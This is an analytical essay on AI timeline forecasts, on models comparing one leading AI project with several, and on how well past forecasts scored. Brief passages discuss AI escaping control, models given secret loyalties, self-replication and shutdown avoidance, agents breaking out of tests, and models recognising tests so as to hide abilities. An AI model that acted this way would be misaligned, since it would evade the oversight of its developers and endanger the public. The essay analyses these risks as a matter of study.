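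titotal also ran the model backward to check it against the past. For 2022, it implied that AI was multiplying the speed of AI research by about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were making researchers slower. This turned out to be a bug. The code assumed that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and it used the geometric mean, 3.06, for the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply the mean to the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months.

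The group's preferred version of the model had another problem. It started from a forecast of when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which differed a lot from the curve's. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed these dates, and agreed to make this clearer. He also conceded that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model and was not representative of it.

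The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. Fixing all of these mistakes and a few smaller problems moved Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal's most important point doesn't depend on any bug. METR's data at the time had only 11 points, and very different curves can pass close to most of them. Six examples, none of which titotal endorses, give these dates for the thresholds chosen by Lifland and his coauthor Nikola Jurkovic:

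| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Horizon of 10 years (Lifland) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual speedup fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

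Choosing any of these curves requires an argument for why its shape is right or why certain data points don't count. The first two curves were too fast, since mid-2026 has passed and the group's August update still placed the automated coder in the future. The other four give dates ranging from 2027 to never. Lifland and his colleagues liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

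### Whether to use a flawed model

titotal concluded that people shouldn't make life decisions using a model that has neither a strong theory behind it nor a good record of matching data. Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question. Going to law school, for example, costs a lot at first and pays off over a career, so it makes less sense if AGI is near. Someone who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away. In his view, a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

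titotal would prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The group agrees, but points out that the phrase can mean very different things. Giving each of the next thousand years the same chance of AGI puts only 1% on the next decade. Giving even a little weight to what the heads of AI companies expect puts much more on it. A person who wants a robust plan still has to decide which dates it should be robust to, and that requires rough probabilities.

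Lifland is right that a poor model can be better than none, and the revisions support him. Kokotajlo moved to later dates because he trusted the model more than his own intuition, so it did more than confirm what he already believed. Critics could also find the bug, a wrongly calculated average that accounted for nine months of the forecast, only because the group had published its code. They could not have found such an error in a forecast based on intuition alone.

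But the same history is a reason to ignore the exact dates. The corrected model still gave about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so a reader who learned from AI 2027 in 2025 that this was a serious possibility could keep that belief, but one who planned around August 2027 would have been relying on a mistake. The scenario's format probably encouraged readers to focus on the exact date, because a month-by-month story is much easier to remember than a distribution that spans decades. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a tradeoff between plausibility and detail, in which a specific story is useful even if that particular version is unlikely.

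Better data may not help much soon with modeling the period after the automated coder. Kokotajlo expects little evidence about that period within a year of the December 2025 release, and thinks that for now, arguments over how to model it matter more than evidence about any parameter's value.

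## Comparing one leading AI project with several

To decide who should build advanced AI, an analyst needs at least two options, the outcomes each could lead to, and a weight for how bad each outcome would be. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, or even how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, aren't enough on their own. Only differences between the options affect the choice, so even an enormous danger is irrelevant to it if the danger adds the same amount of risk to each option.

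People who favor concentration argue that a project without close rivals could spend more time on safety, and that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. People who favor diffusion argue that if one of several projects lost control of its AI, the others could help stop the AI, and that no project would be powerful enough to impose its will on everyone else. All four claims could be true, so which approach is better depends on the size of each effect.

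### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that there are five projects, and that each has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the rest. When this happens, the other projects contain the failure 70% of the time. The chance that at least one project fails is 1 minus the chance that all five succeed, so

risk with five projects = (1 − 0.95⁵) × (1 − 0.7) = 22.6% × 0.3 = 6.8%

A single project has more time for safety, which cuts its chance of failing to 3%. But it has no rivals of comparable strength, so the rest of the world contains only 20% of failures. If the AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, there is also a 5% chance that the project's leaders abuse their power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. Counting that as equally bad,

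risk with one project = 0.03 × 0.8 + (1 − 0.03 × 0.8) × 0.05 = 2.4% + 4.9% = 7.3%

Diffusion comes out ahead by half a percentage point. Since all the inputs are invented, this lead is not evidence that diffusion is better. The model is more useful for finding break-even values. The table shows how far each parameter has to move, with the others unchanged, before concentration becomes the better option.

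| Parameter | Value | Concentration is better if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects under diffusion | 5 | 6 or more |
| Chance that each of them fails | 5% | Above 5.4% |
| Share of failures that the others contain | 70% | Below 68% |
| Chance that a single project fails | 3% | Below 2.4% |
| Share of its failures that the world contains | 20% | Above 37% |
| Chance that its leaders abuse their power | 5% | Below 4.5% |

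Nobody can tell whether rival projects would contain 70% of failures or 65%, so an analyst with these values should call the result a tie.

Small changes to the equations matter just as much. The formula for five projects applies the 70% once, however many of them fail. If the others had to contain each failure separately, with a 70% chance each time, the risk would be 1 − 0.985⁵, or 7.28%, which equals the risk with one project to two decimal places. The model also assumes that none of the five would abuse its power. A 1% chance that one of them does would raise the risk under diffusion to 7.7% and reverse the model's conclusion.

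### When all five projects have the same flaw

The five failures probably wouldn't be independent. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so a flaw that one company misses may be present at all of them. This is the same problem as steps with a common cause, but here it affects the two halves of the formula in opposite directions.

In the extreme case, either all five projects fail or none does, and each still has a 5% chance of failing. The chance of any failure drops from 22.6% to 5%, because the projects no longer fail independently. But when one fails, the others can't help contain it, because they have lost control of their own AI too. It therefore no longer makes sense to assume that they contain 70% of failures, which would put the risk of an uncontained failure at only 1.5%. If the rest of the world contains 20% of such failures, as it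 does for a single project, the risk is 4%. With no containment, it is 5%.

So the shared flaw makes diffusion look safer in this model, even though it removes diffusion's main advantage. This holds only if rivals would have contained less than about 82% of independent failures. If they could have contained 90%, the shared flaw would raise the risk under diffusion from 2.3% to 4%. People who favor diffusion because they expect good AI systems to defend against bad ones therefore have the most reason to worry about shared flaws.

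The risk also depends on whether the flaw replaces the separate risks or adds to them. If each project still has its own 5% chance of failing and there is an additional 5% chance of a flaw that affects all five, the risk is 10.4%. But a single project might have the same flaw, and then its 3% risk estimate is also too low.

### How much weight to give each outcome

So far, abuse of power has counted as much as a catastrophe from an AI that nobody controls. Halving the weight on abuse of power lowers the weighted risk of a single project from 7.3% to 4.8%, which makes a single project clearly better, while doubling it raises the risk to 12.2%. The break-even weight is 0.9, so which option is better depends on whether a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction.

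Delay is another outcome that may deserve a weight. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, rejuvenation medicine would extend this to about 1,400. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy if

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

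which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

A high threshold doesn't mean that launching immediately is best, because the risk may fall if developers wait. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate to slow rate. If it improves very quickly, developers don't have to wait long, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains them little. (The exception is a very high risk that hardly falls at all, where it is best never to launch.)

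He also points out that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, and a single project took a year longer than five competing ones, the delay would add a loss of 0.8 percentage points, more than the whole difference between the options in the small model. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would consider one year's delay trivial by comparison. But Bostrom's basic model can't settle the choice between concentration and diffusion, because it treats the rate of safety progress as given, and that rate may depend on how many projects there are.

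### Racing to the Precipice

The small model assumes without argument that a single project would be safer than each of five rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the effect of rivalry from the competitors' incentives.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is high, skill affects who wins much more than safety does. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

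Armstrong and his coauthors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost are equal when

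*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. (If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety.) More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a larger role for skill raises it.

They also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. These are the disaster risks that their formulas give when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
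| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams cut corners, and the most skilled team wins. The winner will have cut corners only if every team is unskilled, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. If everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind, and the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams.

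Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, so transparency can be harmful in this kind of race. This is a problem for anyone who wants rival projects to monitor each other, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

They suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is an argument for concentration. But their model also supports reducing enmity. With µ at 1, five teams and no information, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the risk from 60% to zero. Cutting the number of teams to two instead would have the same effect.

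The model has no parameters for the main advantages of having several projects. In it, nobody can contain a disaster the winner causes, and the risk figure excludes what a successful winner does with its power. Enmity reflects how much teams fear a rival's victory, but only as a motive for taking risks. If we remove containment and abuse of power from the small model as well, the risk is 22.6% with five projects and 3% with one. Much of the case for merging could therefore result from these omissions.

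### The debate over a single Western project

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the options qualitatively. It examines how centralizing Western development would affect racing, the concentration of power, and information security. Its main concern is abuse of power.

One argument for centralizing is that a project with no Western competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. It might also be able to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. Combining the West's computing power could speed up the project and widen its lead over China, which would allow a longer pause later. A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably access to the US government's best protection. Security matters because anyone who steals an AI model's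 weights, the learned numbers that make it work, gets a powerful AI without having to develop it. In the small model, a theft adds another project, possibly a very careless one.

One argument against a single leading project is that it would face fewer checks on misusing its power. Without competitors of similar ability, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Insiders could more easily give an AI *secret loyalties*, so that it covertly served one person or group. A monopoly would also have little need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world could fall far behind. And it would probably work so closely with the US government that the two would become a single center of power.

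Forethought also doubts that the benefits of centralizing are as large as they look. China might respond to a single project by speeding up its own development and trying harder to steal the weights. If there were several Western companies instead, regulation could limit racing among them, and the government could provide or require strong security for all of them. The companies might also compete to look safest or to find faults in each other's systems. A single project could have checks and balances too, but these would be a matter of policy, and a very powerful project might later ignore them.

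It tentatively concludes that centralizing is probably worse because it would concentrate power, but describes the overall question as very unclear. It says a large enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh the risk from concentrated power, though it treats this as unlikely and doesn't model the trade-off. Its estimate of the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10%, lower than many people's.

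The small model shows how much this estimate could matter. The columns multiply both chances of failure, 5% for each of five projects and 3% for a single one, by the same factor:

| | Half as high | Original values | Four times as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk with five projects | 3.6% | 6.8% | 20.2% |
| Risk with one project | 6.1% | 7.3% | 14.1% |

If alignment is likely to succeed, abuse of power is most of the remaining risk, and diffusion is better. If alignment is likely to fail, having fewer, more careful projects matters more. Two people could therefore accept all of the note's arguments about racing, power and security and still reach different verdicts because one is more pessimistic about alignment.

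The note barely covers two other parts of the small model. Giving more weight to the number of separate chances for something to go wrong would strengthen the case for concentration, while giving more weight to the possibility that other projects contain a failure at one of them would strengthen the case for diffusion. That possibility is LeCun's reason for optimism in the dispute with Yampolskiy.

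A more convincing conclusion in the note is that the quality of a project or of its regulation probably matters more than the number of projects. In the small model, good checks might cut the chance of abuse by a single project to 1%, while bad ones might raise it to 15%, for a total risk of 3.4% or 17%. Under diffusion, good regulation might cut each project's chance of failing to 2%, while bad regulation might raise it to 10%, for a total risk of 2.9% or 12.3%. Both ranges are much wider than the original gap of half a percentage point.

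Some people think economies of scale will leave only one project whatever anyone chooses. Forethought replies that rising costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily one. For instance, if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought's later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a joint project run by several governments. This would still be concentration, but the chance of abuse might be lower if no single government controlled the project.

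### What recent formal models treat as fixed

Several papers from 2026 model how competition affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) studies firms that want to reach AGI first, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan) studies AI labs that compete for commercial leadership. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh) examines when two firms would slow down voluntarily, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues) examines when two states would.

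| Model | What each developer chooses | Treated as fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | The industry's total resources as the number of firms changes |
| Gan | How much computing power to use for capability research | Each lab's total computing power, and the share it spends on safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | Two firms, and the speed at which safety improves |
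| Roussel and colleagues | Whether to race or pause | Two states, and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, explains that firms do this because one that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe.

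In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 60% and each firm has an even chance of the prize otherwise, so each expects 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. If one drops out, the risk falls only to 50%, and that firm expects −50. Neither firm therefore gains by stopping alone, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

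This model supports concentration under some conditions. Merging firms can improve welfare in some environments, and in a market with few firms, giving each one more resources may make AI safer because they have enough to pursue both speed and safety. Restricting computing power after a merger could therefore make AI less safe. But adding a developer can sometimes reduce the risk too, because a public project that puts safety first could lead private rivals to be more careful.

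The model by Roussel and colleagues is more relevant to a single Western project that still has to compete with China. In it, C is the harm from losing control, measured on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. In a simplified case, the rival pauses, losing is worth nothing, and the state is certain to win if it races and certain to lose if it pauses. Racing is then better if 0.85 − 0.15 × C is above zero, so the break-even value of C is about 5.7. A state that considers losing control ten times as bad as winning safely is good would pause.

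Their full model also includes the capability gap between the states and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It has four types of result: both states race, both pause, the leader pauses while the state behind it races, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level, which supports the argument that a larger lead would make it easier for the West to slow down.

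But fixing the risk at 15% hides the fact that better safety would make racing attractive to states that would otherwise have paused. If a well-run central project could race with only a 3% risk, the break-even value of C in the simplified case would rise from 5.7 to about 32. Readers can test other values for a related game in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay with sliders for p(doom) and other parameters.

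*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety improves at the same rate for every player and that players cannot affect this rate. The model therefore leaves out one of the main arguments for concentration, that a project without rivals would invest more in safety. In companion work, players choose how much to invest in safety.

### Several projects under one speed limit

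Choosing between one project and several may be less important than whether several can slow down together. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard of a catastrophe by more than a certain amount:

hurdle = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

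*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If one rule sets the speed for all three labs, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25% a month, because no lab can get ahead and the industry takes the whole hazard into account.

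| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research. When he instead assumes a 25% risk for three racing labs, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

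The formula gives a lone lab the same hurdle as a common rule, and therefore the same risk of about 6%. The lone lab would have only its own computing power, so this comparison is closer to shutting down its rivals than to merging with them. Gan's model has no outcome for abuse of power. If we add a chance of abuse by the lone lab, and count it as equally bad, three racing labs are safer only if that chance is above about 73%. With the lower starting risk, the threshold is 22%. These results strongly favor concentration over an unregulated race. But a common rule reduces the risk just as much without putting one lab in charge, so it is better if there is any chance that a lone lab would abuse its power.

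Like *Racing to the Precipice*, the model leaves out containment. A catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, and the hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. In another version, each additional lab adds its own hazard. Labs sometimes race less in that version, but the total risk still rises with the number of labs.

The rule also has to bind every lab. If one of three labs adopts the slow pace alone, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule reduces the risk about four times as much. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Even if every lab raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the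 labs would also race harder. But a binding rule needs an enforcer with power over all the labs, and that enforcer might abuse its power too.

Gan's other way to slow the race is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take into account the full hazard of its research. In practice, labs would delay publication or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

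Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, a safety threshold advances at a steady speed, and AI that moves beyond it puts both firms at risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Two firms at the same level can race or keep pace with the threshold. Pacing is better for both when

effective hazard > (1 − *g*) × (growth in profits from racing)

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and *g* is one half, pacing gives 5% growth, so it is worthwhile if racing has an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year.

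Each firm might still try to pull ahead. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so the same two firms could end up in a safe world or a dangerous one depending on what each expects the other to do. A parameter for the number of projects can't represent that difference.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can keep new capabilities secret until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking the truce. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want firms to be open about their internal capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, teams take more risks when they know about each other's skill. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down or speed up in response to what they see,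 whereas teams in the earlier model choose their level of safety only once.

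## Checking these models against evidence

Models of AI competition can lead to opposite conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's progress, and analysts can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which is right. A forecast for 2100 may not be scored until then, and if it predicts extinction and proves correct, no one will be left to score it. But some forecasts can be scored sooner, and analysts can ask how much those results reveal about the remaining forecasts.

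### The 2022 forecasts, three years later

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews those answers. Experts and superforecasters had both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

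| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematics olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this partly to luck. Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If a second problem had been that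 hard, both systems would have missed gold, and AI might not have reached it until 2026 or later. Even with a delay of a year or two, the 2035 forecast would still have been years too late.

The four questions aren't independent, because all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved. If they were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied, and someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If the questions amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

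An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion, though. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the crowd forecasts on the platform Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Anyone who uses a superforecaster's estimate for a near-term AI capability should probably raise it.

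The experts' greater accuracy on AI doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general. In the tournament, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

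Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

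### What accuracy shows about long-run risk

Participants' short-run accuracy did not show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between that accuracy and participants' views on various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant.

This result is disappointing for both sides, since neither can claim the better forecasters. But it is a rather weak test of beliefs about AI, because most of the accuracy score comes from questions about other subjects. Someone can predict the price of hydrogen well without knowing anything about whether an AI would pursue harmful goals.

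The tournament also used a substitute for accuracy, called *reciprocal scoring*, on questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. The most accurate predictions of other people's answers earned the highest scores. Hadshar, who analyzed the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that people who did well at this were less worried about AI:

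| Extinction from AI by 2100, median | Whole group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

Reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do on long-range ones. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people. And the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which is a different skill from predicting AI. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

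After the tournament, the organizers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The answers give a better idea of how much the benchmark results should matter. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among experts. If we assume that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrived by 2070, dividing each group's first figure by its second gives the probability of AGI by 2070 that its answers imply. The shares use the logarithmic accounting from the first section.

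| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI by 2070 (implied) | 33% | 22.5% | 1.5 | 18% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 | 82% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 | 100% |

The medians come from small and slightly different samples, so these figures are rough. Still, benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first row, which accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. If the superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070, their risk estimate would rise to 1%. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate would be 6%.

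More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but both groups consider a no far more likely. That result would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about who was right.

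The institute's newer panel, LEAP, may do better because it asks many more questions about AI. Its members disagree a lot about some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% on a difficult programming benchmark by 2030, well above the median forecast. The institute plans to check who was most accurate on questions like this and then look at what those people believe about other topics.

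### Forecasts for 2025

A survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, tested a group with very different views. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

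| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the score of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
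| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but worse on what AI would do in the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although they probably expected more of AI than nearly anyone else. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

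This is a bad sign for chains like Carlsmith's. Their first steps are about capabilities, where forecasters can extrapolate from long series of scores. The later steps are about deployment, damage and government responses, where such data are scarce and even one-year forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

In the survey, people who expected very advanced AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that benchmark forecasts may not separate the two groups, because someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for advanced AI if they doubt that benchmark scores reflect how well AI can do real work. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree about this. On a hypothesis map, their disagreement would be about the arrow from benchmark scores to real work, which the survey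 didn't test because it scored only the benchmark forecasts themselves.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in a similar way. It found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later revised this figure upward. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario placed in spring 2027, two years after its publication in April 2025, would happen about a year later, in spring 2028.

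That is a fairly good result for such a detailed scenario, and it is evidence against the view that progress would stop in 2025. It is much weaker evidence for the model behind the scenario. Several of the curves that titotal drew through METR's data also predicted fast progress in 2025 but diverged widely afterwards. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will speed up its own development once it can take over research, and a year in which people still directed that research can't show how large the effect will be. The grade also came from the people who wrote the scenario, and its upward revision shows that it depends on which measurements are available at the time.

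### Whether the METR question has an answer yet

The best convergent crux in the 2023 collaboration was whether METR would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The question stays open until the end of 2030. It could be answered yes before then, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 isn't enough to settle it.

The crux requires METR or a similar group to find all three abilities. The closest finding in the 2025 survey is that OpenAI raised its risk level for model autonomy from low to medium. Epoch AI describes this category as covering abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement. But OpenAI was rating its own systems, and medium was only the second of four levels.

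If AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers, the incident could provide some of the evidence needed for the question to resolve as yes. The agents would have acted in the real world, and they might have gained resources there. But an investigator would also have to establish that they copied themselves and kept running while their developer tried to shut them down, and a break-in requires neither. People who watch such an incident may reasonably change their minds before then, so the question could resolve after most of the change in opinion it was supposed to measure.

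A no may also be less informative than the participants assumed in 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Yael, the concerned participant in the earlier example, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and expected to lower it to 19.4% after a no. If one in five models with the three abilities hid them from the testers, a no would lower Yael's estimate only to 20.3%, a reduction about a quarter smaller than Yael expected.

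### The case against using the numbers

Perhaps governments should ignore long-run forecasts that can't be shown to be reliable, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics. For extinction by AI, there are no similar cases to count and no comparable theory to calculate from. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record on elections or wars doesn't show that they can judge an event that has never happened.

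Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance. These are the tournament's two medians for extinction from AI. Each disaster that doesn't happen favors the second forecaster by a factor of 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or 1.027. It would take about 112 such questions in a row without a disaster to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the second forecaster's favor. The 38 questions scored so far are far too few to settle such a dispute, and most of them weren't about disasters.

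Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a democratic government needs to justify burdensome restrictions with reasons that people can examine, which a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

The usual reply, much like Lifland's defense of imperfect models, is that a government can't avoid such estimates by refusing to write them down. Suppose a safety rule would cost 1 unit and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule because every estimate is unreliable acts as it would if it were confident that the chance was below 0.2%. It might instead doubt that the rule would work, but then it is relying on a low estimate of the rule's effect.

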